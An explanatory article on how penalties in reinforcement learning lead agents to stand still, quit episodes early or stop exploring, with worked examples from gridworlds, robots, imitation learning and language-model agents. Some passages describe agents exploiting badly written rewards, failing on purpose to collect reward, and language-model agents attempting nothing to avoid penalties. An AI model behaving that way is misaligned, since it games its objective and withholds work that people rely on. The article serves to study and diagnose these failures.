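# Large negative rewards and overcautious behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

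## What are negative rewards, and what does a conservative agent do?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, usually under rules written by a human designer. Negative rewards act as penalties, which designers use to keep a robot from falling, for example, or to make a program finish its task quickly. This often works as intended, but sometimes the agent learns to avoid the penalty in a way that defeats the purpose, by standing still, ending its task as early as it can, no longer trying anything new, or refusing every gamble. Engineers who see such overcautious behaviour need to know whether it follows from the rewards they wrote or from a fault in the learning. Psychologists and philosophers may instead ask how far it resembles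 the effects of fear on people and animals.

### The learning loop in a small grid

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a teaching tool in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and on each turn moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal, in the opposite corner, gives a reward of +10, and falling into either of two pits along the way gives −10. Every other move gives −0.1, including bumping into a wall, which leaves the agent where it was. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a pit, and the agent then starts again from the top-left corner.

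In this grid, each cell is a state, each move is an action, and one run from the start to an ending is an episode. The 0.1 deducted for each move is a step penalty. The −10 is a terminal penalty because the event that triggers it also ends the episode. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. In larger problems a neural network usually represents the policy, but a table is enough for 25 cells.

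The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The shortest route to the goal takes eight moves. The first seven each give a reward of −0.1 and the last gives 10, so the return is 10 − 0.7 = 9.3. Designers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At Jueng's setting of γ = 0.95, the goal's 10 points count for 10 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 6.98 and the seven small penalties for about −0.60, so the discounted return is 6.38. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets γ as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the next reward, and in Jueng's runs such an agent never solved the task.

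At the start the agent has no information about where the goal and the pits are. For every pair of state and action it keeps a value estimate, or Q-value: its current estimate of the return that will follow that action in that state. After each move it corrects the estimate for the move it has just made:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between what the action now appears to be worth and the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α (0.3 by default in Jueng's tool) sets the fraction of the error that each update corrects.

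Suppose that all estimates begin at zero and the agent reaches the goal by chance. The episode ends there, so there is no future value to add. The error is 10, and the estimate for that last move rises to 3. The next time the agent enters the neighbouring cell, the move that took it there has a target of −0.1 + 0.95 × 3 = 2.75, so its estimate rises too. Value spreads back from the goal like this, one cell per visit. A first fall into a pit lowers the estimate for that move to −3, but this hardly affects the estimates for earlier moves, because the formula uses the highest estimate among the next actions and the agent can usually step somewhere else.

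An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would keep to the first tolerable route it found. Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain to learn about them. Jueng's agent explores crudely, making a random move with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise taking the move with the highest estimate. Other designers add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching situations that are new to the agent. Some reward policy entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. A more even policy is not necessarily better. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a rabbit on a grid, where a carrot gives +5, poison −5 and leaving the grid −10. The rabbit's more even policy is worse because it more often leads away from the carrot and toward the poison.

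Two families of algorithm recur in the experiments on penalties. Value learning estimates what each action is worth and favours the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the rule above, is the standard example, and the deep Q-network (DQN) replaces its table with a neural network. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly to raise the expected return. REINFORCE weights each action by the return that followed it, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an estimate of how much better than usual the action was and limits how far one update can move the policy.

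### Four forms of caution

A conservative policy gives up reward it could have earned in order to avoid penalties. Legged robots are a clear example, because a conservative one may do nothing at all. Their designers typically reward them for moving at a commanded speed and penalise effort and rough motion, so a robot that stands still avoids most of the penalties. In the experiments of *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), low penalties on joint torque and velocity led to unnatural movement, and high ones led to a robot that simply stood. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same behaviour in another four-legged robot. Both projects avoided this by starting with weak penalties and strengthening them during training.

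*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tasks for diagnosing learning algorithms, isolates the habit of ending episodes early in a world of three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. If every step gives a reward of −1, the agent does best by ending the episode at once; if every step gives +1, it should stay until time runs out. Agents behave similarly in more complex tasks. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports on agents that learn from demonstrations, using a reward that the algorithm itself constructs. In a task with several possible endings, agents with negative rewards finished sooner than agents with neutral ones and succeeded less often. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode.

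An agent that avoids exploration may still keep moving. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN agent on a small island where entering the water brought a penalty and ended the episode, and only the goal cell gave a positive reward. After early penalties, the agent's value estimates were low for safe and risky cells alike. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended at the 100-step limit, and it did not consistently reach the goal.

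An agent is risk-averse, in the strict sense, if it prefers the less variable of two options with the same average reward. If one action always gives a reward of 3 and another gives 10 or −4 with equal probability, both average 3, so an agent that always chooses the first is risk-averse but loses nothing by it over many trials. If the 10 became 12, the second action would average 4, and an agent that still refused it would give up an average of one point per choice to avoid the chance of −4.

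All of this caution has drawbacks, even for a designer who cares about safety. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) scored agents on a measure, hidden from the agents, that combined task success with safety. They noted that an agent that does nothing, though safe in their grids, might score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

### Best policy or exploration failure?

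A policy can be cautious for two reasons. It may be the best policy under the reward as the designer wrote it, in which case the learning has worked and the remedy is to change the reward. Or the agent may have settled on a worse policy because it stopped trying the actions that would have shown it a better one. This is an exploration failure, and the remedy is to change how the agent learns, since the reward may be sound. The agent's behaviour can be identical in both cases, so observing it is not enough to tell them apart.

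In a small world, we can check whether an agent is overcautious by computing the best policy and comparing it with the learned one. The usual method is value iteration, which needs the full rules of the world, which the learner lacks. It starts with any guess at the value of each cell, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next cell. Each sweep through the cells multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so at γ = 0.95 less than one per cent of the original error remains after a hundred sweeps.

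Jueng applied this test to an edit that students like to make, changing the reward for falling into a pit. The nearest pit is four moves from the start, so with a pit reward of R, going there is worth R × 0.95³ minus about 0.29 for the three moves before the fall. The route to the goal is worth 6.38 regardless of the pit reward.

| Pit reward | Return from the goal route | Return from the nearest pit | Best policy | Learned policy |
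|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6.38 | −8.86 | goal | goal |
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | goal | pit, in 10 of 10 runs |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | pit | pit, in 10 of 10 runs |

The pit becomes the better choice only when R exceeds about 7.77. At +20, the agent is therefore maximising its reward, and the fault lies in the reward. At +5, the agent ends in the pit just as reliably, even though the goal would earn it more reward. The pit is close, and falling in ends the episode before the agent can reach the goal, so the goal's higher value rarely spreads back to earlier states. The same algorithm finds the goal without trouble when the pits give −10, so a broken learner is an unlikely explanation. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if it keeps trying every action in every state, and 600 episodes that nearly all end at the nearest pit fall far short of that. Jueng admits to first misreading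 the +5 result as reward hacking, which means exploiting a badly written reward.

The pit in that experiment gives a positive reward, so the result demonstrates exploration failure but is not evidence about punishment. The same test works for penalties. In the unedited grid, an agent that bumped against the edge forever would receive −0.1 per step, a discounted total of −0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = −2. That is much better than the −8.86 for a fall but much worse than the 6.38 for reaching the goal, so an agent that settled on bumping would have failed to explore. Without the goal, bumping forever would be an optimal policy.

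*RLVP* (2026), a study of training with penalties that a program can check, found something close to this second case. When the researchers kept the penalty and removed all reward for the outcome, success fell to zero in every run, a result they call the inaction trap. An agent that attempts nothing incurs no penalty, and under that reward no score is higher than zero. The study therefore advises against penalising unproductive steps, for example, because the easiest way for an agent to avoid them is to do nothing.

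Value iteration is impractical for larger problems because the number of states grows too fast, but we can still show that a learned policy is not optimal by finding a better one under the same reward. Mani and colleagues in effect did this when they gave a second DQN agent the distance from each cell to the nearest water, and that agent reached the goal. The first agent already received an image of the entire island, so it could have followed the same policy, and its oscillation counts as an exploration failure. The walking robots are a less certain case. The 2019 team describes standing still as a local minimum, a policy that no small change improves, which implies that a better policy exists further away. But a robot that walks under weak penalties and keeps walking as they grow could also be stuck in a local minimum. Only comparing the returns of the two policies at full penalty would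 show which is better.

It is sometimes unclear whether an agent failed to learn or learned what its reward favoured. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) studies a simulated robot arm that must reach a target among pillars. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and one version of the policy collapsed to colliding 100% of the time. The researchers treated this as a failure to learn and let episodes continue after a collision. But the arm was also penalised at every step, by a fixed amount plus an amount based on its distance from the target, so crashing early reduced the total of these penalties. Depending on the size of the collision penalty, the reward may have favoured crashing.

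### Fear, punishment and pain

Threatened people and animals tend to attend to fewer cues and consider fewer actions, which is called fear-induced narrowing here. A penalized agent that shuttles between two cells looks rather similar. If punishment narrows what an artificial learner tries, and this makes it worse at problems that call for flexibility, then punishment would be an unproductive way to motivate advanced artificial minds, whether or not it would also be wrong. The resemblance alone does not establish that the agent has a functional analogue of fear, meaning a state with the same causes and effects on behaviour as fear, whether or not the agent feels anything.

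A negative reward is not by itself evidence of pain. In the Q-learning rule, a reward acts only through the error, and the estimate for the move into the cell beside the goal goes up even though its reward is −0.1. The zero point is also partly a convention. In a task of fixed length, a designer could add 10 to every reward in Jueng's scheme, and no reward would be negative but the best policy would stay the same. The sign does matter once an agent can end its own episodes, as *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves for idealized agents.

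## When is doing nothing, or ending the episode early, the best policy?

An agent that can do nothing or end its episode early sometimes earns the highest return by doing so. We can find out when by comparing that return with the returns of its other options.

### Refusing to try

Suppose that an agent can attempt a task or do nothing. An attempt succeeds with probability p and then pays G, while a failure costs P. Doing nothing pays 0. The expected return of an attempt is pG − (1 − p)P, which is above zero only if

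P < pG / (1 − p)

If success earns a reward of G = 1 and has probability p = 0.9, acting beats doing nothing only when the penalty for failure is below pG/(1 − p) = 9. With a penalty of 10, the agent should not act, because ten attempts would on average win nine points and lose ten. The limit is 1 for an agent that succeeds half the time and about 0.11 for one that succeeds one time in ten, so a penalty that an expert can ignore may deter a beginner who would have become an expert with practice. If wrong answers lose points, the same formula gives the confidence a language model needs for answering to beat abstaining. If success earns no reward, the limit is zero and any penalty makes inaction the best policy, as in the inaction trap that *RLVP* reports.

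The limit is the same if the agent can retry until it succeeds. It fails (1 − p)/p times on average before its first success, so its expected total reward is G − P(1 − p)/p, which is positive under the same condition.

Discounting does move the limit if failure and success take different amounts of time. If success comes at step n and failure at step m, the limit becomes γⁿ⁻ᵐ pG / (1 − p). Learners often fail early and succeed late, which makes inaction more attractive. If failure comes 25 steps sooner than success would and γ = 0.95, the limit of 9 drops to about 2.5.

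### Quitting

Now suppose that every step costs c, that the goal is n steps away and pays G, and that the agent can end the episode at once at a cost of C. Finishing returns G − nc and quitting returns −C, so quitting wins when

C < nc − G

With c = 1, n = 30 and G = 10, the limit is 20. A designer who charges one point per step to make the agent hurry, and 15 points for a crash, has made crashing the best policy, since it loses 15 points and finishing the task loses 20. With discounting, the condition is

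C < c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) − γⁿ⁻¹G

Discounting at γ = 0.95 lowers the limit to about 13.4, because the agent gives less weight to both the later step penalties and the goal. If the agent cannot reach the goal, the limit is c/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

A well-known story of an agent that kills itself to avoid a loss can be tested against these limits. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a Chinese article translated in the ChinAI newsletter, relays a designer's account of a game in which wolves hunt sheep. The reward was 10 for catching a sheep, with a penalty of 1 for running into a boulder and 0.1 for every second of delay. As training went on, the wolves got worse at catching sheep and learned to run into the boulder and die. A wolf that never catches anything does lose less this way, since ten seconds of fruitless chasing carries the same penalty as the boulder.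 But a wolf that could catch a sheep for certain should prefer the boulder only if the catch would take more than 110 seconds. Unless even a skilled hunt took about two minutes, hitting the boulder was the best option only for wolves that could not hunt, and a better policy existed under the same reward.

In many tasks, the failure that a designer penalises also ends the episode, as a fall might. The penalty can then be too small as well as too large, because a small one can make failing on purpose the best policy. Take the example above, with a reward of −1 per step, and suppose that the episode times out after 100 steps and that an attempt takes 30 steps and succeeds with probability p. Success gives a reward of 10, and a crash gives a penalty of P. Standing still returns −100, crashing at once returns −P, and trying returns 9 − 0.1P − 30 if p = 0.9. Trying is then the best policy only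 if P is between about 23 and 790. At p = 0.5, that range shrinks to between 50 and 150. Below p ≈ 0.27, trying is never best, so the agent does best by crashing when P is below 100 and by standing still when P is above 100.

### The 4×3 grid

The standard illustration of how rewards change the best policy comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid four cells wide and three high, with one cell walled off in the middle row. The top-right corner is an exit with reward +1, and the cell directly below it is an exit with reward −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent hits a wall, it stays where it is. Every cell other than the exits gives the same reward r, and there is no discounting.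 Changing only r produces very different best policies.

| Reward per step, r | Best policy |
|---|---|
| below −1.65 | head for the nearest exit, even the −1 |
| −0.45 to −0.085 | take the shortest route to the +1 exit and accept the risk of slipping into the −1 |
| −0.04 | go the long way round when close to the −1 exit, but accept small risks in a few cells |
| −0.022 to 0 | take no risk at all |
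| above 0 | never leave |

The top row of the table is an example of the quitting inequality. The cell beside the bad exit is one move from that exit and two moves from the good one. If moves were reliable, the agent would quit from there only when the penalty for the extra step exceeded the 2-point difference between the exits. Because the agent slips, the longer route takes more than two moves on average and may end in the bad exit anyway, so a step penalty of about 1.65 is enough to make quitting the better choice.

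When the penalty per step is close to zero, an observer who saw only the agent bumping repeatedly into a wall could easily mistake the best policy for a failure of learning. In the cell beside the bad exit, the agent walks into the wall on the opposite side. Four times in five it stays where it is, and otherwise it slips up or down, so it needs five moves on average to get away. At r = −0.02 those moves add up to a penalty of 0.1, and the agent may then have a longer walk ahead of it. Heading straight up would be quicker but would carry about a one-in-nine chance of ending at −1 instead of close to +1.

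Two of the bounds printed in the chapter are slightly wrong. Solving its equations confirms −0.0850 and −0.0221, but gives −1.6497 instead of −1.6284 and −0.4526 instead of −0.4278. The second correction can be checked in the corner below the bad exit, where the agent can go up into the exit or left, back toward the rest of the grid. If v is the value of the cell to the left, going left is better by 0.7(v + 1), so the agent should go left whenever v is above −1. With the best moves elsewhere, v is about 3.82r + 0.73, which reaches −1 at r = −0.4526. At r = −0.4278, v is −0.91, so going left is still better. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) reuse the chapter's bounds and have the agent beside the bad exit heading for the good one at every r below −1.6284, which is correct only down to −1.6497.

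In this grid, a larger penalty at the bad exit makes the agent more careful, but a larger penalty per step makes it bolder, because a safe detour takes more steps. Gao's general rule is "the better the conditions, the more conservative the policy". A small change in the step penalty can be enough to change the agent's route. From the bottom cell of the third column, the agent goes the long way round at the textbook's usual reward of −0.04 per step, but takes the shortcut at −0.045. A deadline has a similar effect. According to the chapter, an agent in this cell with three moves left must head straight for the +1 exit, while one with a hundred moves has time to take the safe route.

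If r is above zero, the agent avoids both exits forever, even the one that gives a reward of +1, because it can collect an unlimited total by staying.

### What a finished episode is worth

The grid's last row depends on a convention that most learning algorithms share. No state follows the end of an episode, so the algorithm adds zero future value to the last reward. This is equivalent to treating the end as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0.

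A value of zero for ending an episode is neutral only if the rewards during the episode average about zero. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every step gives −1. Continuing forever is then worth −100, so ending the episode is 100 points better. If every step gives +1, ending is 100 points worse. The tendency to end episodes early under all-negative rewards is called termination bias, and the tendency to prolong them under all-positive rewards is called survival bias.

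Neither behaviour is a learning error. If the designer wants the agent to finish as soon as possible, negative step rewards express that correctly. Problems arise when the designer assumes the sign of the rewards is arbitrary. If the agent can end the task, adding a constant k to every reward gives it an extra k for each additional step it survives.

Kobayashi (2023) tested this effect directly in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, training agents on the same tasks twice, once with a constant added to make all rewards positive and once with a constant that made them all negative. One task was to balance a jointed pole on a cart, where the episode ends if the pole falls. One algorithm was based on PPO and another on soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy and value estimates together and adds a bonus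 for policy entropy. Each figure below is the average return over 12 training runs in one simulator.

| Algorithm | All rewards positive | All rewards negative | All rewards negative, with Kobayashi's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-based | 5,501 | 35.6 | 6,020 |
| SAC-based | 8,662 | 35.5 | 8,132 |

When rewards were negative and the state after termination was given the usual value of zero, both algorithms collapsed to almost the same tiny return, as one would expect of agents that drop the pole at once. The fix replaces the zero with a deliberately low value, and makes it less pessimistic when the agent's state seems to have settled. Kobayashi argues that an agent that undervalues an ending will only look for other endings, whereas one that overvalues an ending can learn to fail on purpose.

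That trade can do harm, since a low value also discourages endings that the designer wants. The fix did worse on one task, again with negative rewards, in which an arm reaches for a target. The PPO-based agent averaged −11.4 there with the fix and −8.6 without it. Returns varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of about 4,200 around the 6,020 in the table.

### Rewards with an accidental sign

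Termination and survival bias are hardest to notice when an algorithm builds the reward itself. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's demonstrations. It outputs D, its estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. Researchers commonly compute the reward as either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. Both formulas rank actions in the same order, but the first encourages the agent to prolong the episode, while the second encourages it to end the episode early.

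*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) works through an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A trained discriminator gives rewards of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second, and roughly zero for going back, which the expert never does. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path returns about 0.77. An agent that goes back once and repeats the first move before finishing returns about 1.06. It imitates the expert less well but earns more reward, because it collects the reward for the first move twice and discounting barely reduces the later rewards.

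*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* generalises the point to an agent that follows the expert until the last step and then loops forever, alternating between expert moves that give reward R and other moves that give 0. Looping yields at least as much return as finishing when the discount factor γ satisfies γ ≥ 1 − γ², or about γ ≥ 0.618. Designers almost always use a value well above that.

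All-negative rewards have the opposite fault of encouraging agents to end episodes early, which can make an algorithm look better than it is. The same study fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step gave the same negative reward and the demonstrations had no influence. In the simpler grids, where reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode, agents still learned to reach it. Success in those grids is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned anything from the expert.

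*DERAIL* separates these effects with two versions of a three-state world, one that gives +1 for every step and one that gives −1. It tested three published implementations of GAIL, with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert when the best policy was to keep going, but did worse than a random policy when it was to stop. The third succeeded at stopping and failed at keeping going. Testing an implementation on only one of the tasks would have missed either its success or its failure.

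Another method learned a reward from human-style comparisons between stretches of behaviour. It compared stretches of equal length and ignored early endings, so every stretch was equivalent and the reward stayed at its random starting values. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance.

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed dropping the assumption that the end of an episode is worth zero. They add a marker to the state showing that the episode is over, so the discriminator can learn a reward for the finished state as it does for any other. Ending early then becomes attractive to the agent if the expert's episodes end early, but not if the expert keeps going. The researchers also tried calculating the finished state's value directly with the formula for an infinite sum, but found this much less stable.

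The fix does not fully handle tasks that can end in more than one way. In one grid from the 2020 study on neutral rewards, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. A single finished state does not distinguish between these endings, and agents trained with the fix settled on worse policies in tasks of this kind. The evidence is thin because the study used three runs per method and a version of the fix that the researchers had adapted to a different type of learning algorithm.

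That study favours a reward that can be positive or negative, log D − log(1 − D). Its proof assumes a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for every expert move and −R for every other move. Looping then gains nothing, because the penalty for each wrong move cancels the reward for the next right one, and ending the episode early earns less than following the expert to the end. But Kostrikov and colleagues had already criticised this formula, which an earlier imitation algorithm used. At the start of training, the discriminator can easily tell the agent from an expert, so most of the agent's rewards are negative and it learns to end episodes early.

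The two claims are compatible. The proof shows that the expert's path is the best policy once the discriminator is perfect, but not that an agent will learn to follow it. An agent that rarely makes the expert's move receives −R at most steps, so at that stage it loses least by ending the episode early.

### A robot that does the splits

A bonus can also create the bias, even when a penalty seems to be the cause. Algorithms that reward policy entropy usually add the bonus at every step and nothing after the episode ends. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows the effect on a chain of five positions, where each step carries a penalty of 0.05 and reaching the far end stops the episode. A SAC agent that moves at random starts with an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so its net reward is about +0.09 per step and it earns the most by never reaching the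 end. With the weight of the bonus fixed, the agent made hardly any progress. When the algorithm could lower the weight, the agent learned the task, but slowly. The opposite bias can also occur, because the entropy of a continuous action, such as how hard to turn a motor, can be negative. The bonus then penalises each step, and the agent tends to end its episodes too soon.

The same problem appeared in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that earns up to 300 points for walking to the end of a course and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the episode. After about a million steps of training, a SAC robot learned to do the splits on the ground and stay there until the time limit of 1,600 steps. SAC's entropy bonus seems at least partly responsible, because two variants that changed how the bonus was used learned faster than ordinary SAC and reached better final results under the same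 fall penalty. SACLite left the bonus out of the value estimates, and SACZero shifted it so that it averaged zero. On a harder course with pits and stairs, SACLite also beat SACZero, so even the shifted bonus did some harm.

The comparison is good evidence that the bonus caused the failure. It does not rule out that the fall penalty contributed, since all three versions included it, and a robot that earns more reward from longer episodes clearly benefits from a posture in which it cannot fall.

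The reward favoured the splits only for a while, because the algorithm lowered the weight of the bonus as training went on. The bonus had largely faded by about 1.2 million steps, but at 2 million steps the robot was still doing the splits, even though it was earning almost nothing and could have earned far more by walking.

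## Why do agents stop exploring when the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged?

An agent sometimes gives up on a task even when attempting it is still the best policy under the penalty. This happens because the agent has to learn while it is bad at the task, when it collects far more penalties than a good agent would.

### The beginner's trap

Suppose that success gives a reward of 1 and failure a penalty of 5. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten averages +0.4 per attempt, while a beginner that succeeds one time in ten averages −4.4. For now the beginner does better by doing nothing, so the penalty deters it from the practice that would make the task worth attempting.

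Practice could still increase total reward in the long run. If the beginner's success rate rose steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 over a thousand attempts, it would lose about 2,000 points and regain them over the next 5,000 attempts. Standard algorithms ignore this long-term gain because they maximise the return of an episode, not the total reward over training. They treat a failure as a loss of 5 points and give no value to what the agent could learn from it.

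Whether the agent keeps exploring depends on whether it learns the task before it stops attempting it. Let a be the probability that the agent makes an attempt and p the probability that an attempt succeeds. If success earns 1, failure earns −5 and not attempting earns 0, the expected return is a(6p − 5), so attempting is better than not attempting only when p is above 5/6. A policy-gradient method changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on the return. If both adjust at the same speed, a changes at the rate 6p − 5 and p at the rate 6a. While p is below 5/6, the agent therefore attempts the task less and less, which slows its improvement.

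In this simple model, a² − (p − 5/6)² stays constant during training, where a is how often the agent attempts the task and p is its success rate, so the outcome depends on where the agent starts. Suppose two agents have the same reward, the same best policy and a starting success rate of 10%. One starts by attempting the task 80% of the time. Its attempt rate falls to about 32%, by which point its success rate has reached 5/6, and then rises again. The other starts at 70% and stops attempting the task completely when its success rate is about 61%. The tipping point for these agents is a starting attempt rate of 73%, and a penalty of 1 instead of 5 would lower it to 40%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real networks do not adjust skill and willingness to try at equal speeds.

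### An invisible path

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) report a similar failure to explore with a very small penalty. In their MysteryPath task, the agent must follow a path from its starting cell to a goal. It can see its own position and the goal but not the path, and if it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode of at most 128 steps, then changes for the next episode. The agent has to discover the path by falling off it and then remember which steps were safe.

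The researchers used a version of PPO to train six kinds of neural network, five with some form of memory and one, a control, without. In the basic task, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and nothing else affected the reward. In the penalised task, each step off the path also reduced the reward by 1/128, or about 0.008. An agent would have to fall off the path at all 128 steps to lose as much reward as the goal gave.

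The table gives the success rate near the end of training, averaged over ten runs of 20 million steps each. E3B and NovelD are exploration bonuses.

| Network | No penalty, no bonus | Penalty, no bonus | Penalty with E3B | Penalty with NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
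| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Without an added exploration bonus, the penalty reduced every network's score to zero. For the last 80% of training, the typical agent never fell, never reached the goal and used all 128 steps of each episode. Its policy entropy stayed high because it still chose actions quite randomly, but only in cells where doing so brought no penalty. PPO's small entropy bonus did not help. A very random policy can still keep the agent in a few familiar cells, where it discovers nothing new.

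The agents' value estimates were not the cause either, because they correctly predicted a return of about zero. Agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they had no reward of 1 to learn from. *RLVP* attributes the inaction trap it describes in language-model agents to a similar problem. When every attempt at a task fails, the penalty is often the only signal the agents can learn from.

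Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable. Strictly, they are avoidable only for an agent that knows the path, and since each episode has a new path, even an ideal agent would have to risk some falls. Even so, the agents that stopped exploring failed to find better policies that existed under the same penalised reward. An agent that waits in safe cells gets a return of 0. With the E3B bonus, GatedDeltaNet finished training with a success rate of 0.63 and seven falls per episode. The falls reduced its return by about 0.05, to roughly 0.57, before discounting and without counting the bonus. The GRU network, with a success rate of 0.22 and 14 falls, still had a return of about 0.11.

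The network without memory is an exception. Even without the penalty, it succeeded only 6% of the time, and the reward from that success rate would offset the penalties for about eight falls per episode. If it fell more often than that, waiting was the best it could do.

A small positive reward had almost the same effect as the penalty, so the freeze does not require punishment. In another version of the task, the researchers removed the penalty and gave the agent about 0.0008 each time it re-entered a cell it already knew. Collecting this reward forever would earn the agent at most 0.16, much less than the 1 point for reaching the goal, but success in the five networks with memory still fell to between 0.02 and 0.07. In both versions, familiar cells gave a slightly better immediate reward than unfamiliar ones, and the reward for exploring was too far away for the agent to find.

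### Paying the agent to explore

Both bonuses restored learning. With either bonus, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet did about as well under the penalty as without it. Agents also found the goal quickly, first reaching it within 10,000 steps in each of the 12 bonus runs that the researchers list individually.

E3B gives a bonus at every step, and a larger one when the agent's current observation is unlike the others in the same episode. NovelD gives a bonus only the first time the agent makes an observation in an episode, and only if that observation is sufficiently newer to the agent, over all of its training, than the previous one. E3B's average bonus per step was 2.6 times the penalty for a fall and NovelD's was only 0.3 times, yet the networks recovered about equally well with either. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus only needs to break the stagnation, not exceed the penalty.

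The averages do not quite establish this. NovelD gives most of its bonus on a few steps, so the average can be low even if the bonus is large when the agent tries something new. If it gave a bonus on fewer than about three steps in ten, the typical bonus was larger than the penalty. A bonus can also work without outweighing the penalty. It makes an unvisited cell on the path worth more than a familiar one, so an agent that never accepts a fall still has a reason to walk further along the part of the path it knows.

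Exploration bonuses have drawbacks. The agents that recovered did so by falling about 6 to 14 times per episode, which is harmless in a grid but might not be for a robot. When the researchers made the E3B bonus about three times larger in a test without the penalty, success dropped to zero in both of the networks they tried, though they ran each one only once. Where the agent already received a reward for each step of progress along the path, adding E3B lowered average success across the five networks with memory from 0.49 to 0.39.

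### A task with no free place to wait

The same researchers added a matching penalty to a second task, MemoryS13, and saw no collapse. The agent starts near an object, such as a key or a ball, and must walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at a junction. It sees only a small area around itself, so it has to look for the first object deliberately. The penalty is 1/845 per move, where 845 is the maximum number of steps in an episode. The GRU, LSTM and RetNet networks succeeded about half the time with or without the penalty, no better than guessing. GatedDeltaNet fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and Mamba-2 from 0.86 to 0.79, but these drops are small compared with the variation between runs.

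Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that an agent in MysteryPath can move around on safe cells without penalty, whereas in MemoryS13 every move is penalised. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With a penalty of 1 on every step until the car reached the goal, exploration was no longer the bottleneck.

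But the paper's appendix lists an action in MemoryS13, called "done", that an agent could repeat without penalty until time ran out. A simpler explanation may be that guessing earns a high average reward. An agent that walks to the junction and picks an object at random wins half the time. Even if the walk took 30 moves, it would lower the agent's expected reward by only about 0.04, to about 0.46. An untrained agent in MemoryS13 therefore already gains from trying, while one in MysteryPath falls many times before its first success. On this account, the collapse depends on how rarely an untrained agent succeeds, as in the beginner's trap, as well as on whether it can wait without penalty.

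The two tasks differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. A cleaner test would penalise every step in an otherwise unchanged MysteryPath, or make the path short enough for a random agent to finish sometimes. The experiment also covers only small grid worlds and one family of learning algorithms. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the opposite effect in a larger system, where a different, small penalty widened exploration in language-model agents.

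### How a penalty spreads to safe states

In MysteryPath, agents learned accurately which steps were penalised and avoided them. In the island task of Mani and colleagues, the DQN agent that ended up moving back and forth near the start had also given low values to safe cells.

The experiment used four versions of the island, with different starting points, goals and water cells, and chose one at random for each episode so that the agent could not memorise a sequence of moves. The agent that also received its distance from the water learned low value estimates for cells beside the water and high ones for cells further inland. Both agents explored widely at first, but the agent without this information then retreated. The task has no action for staying still, so the closest it could come to doing nothing was moving back and forth.

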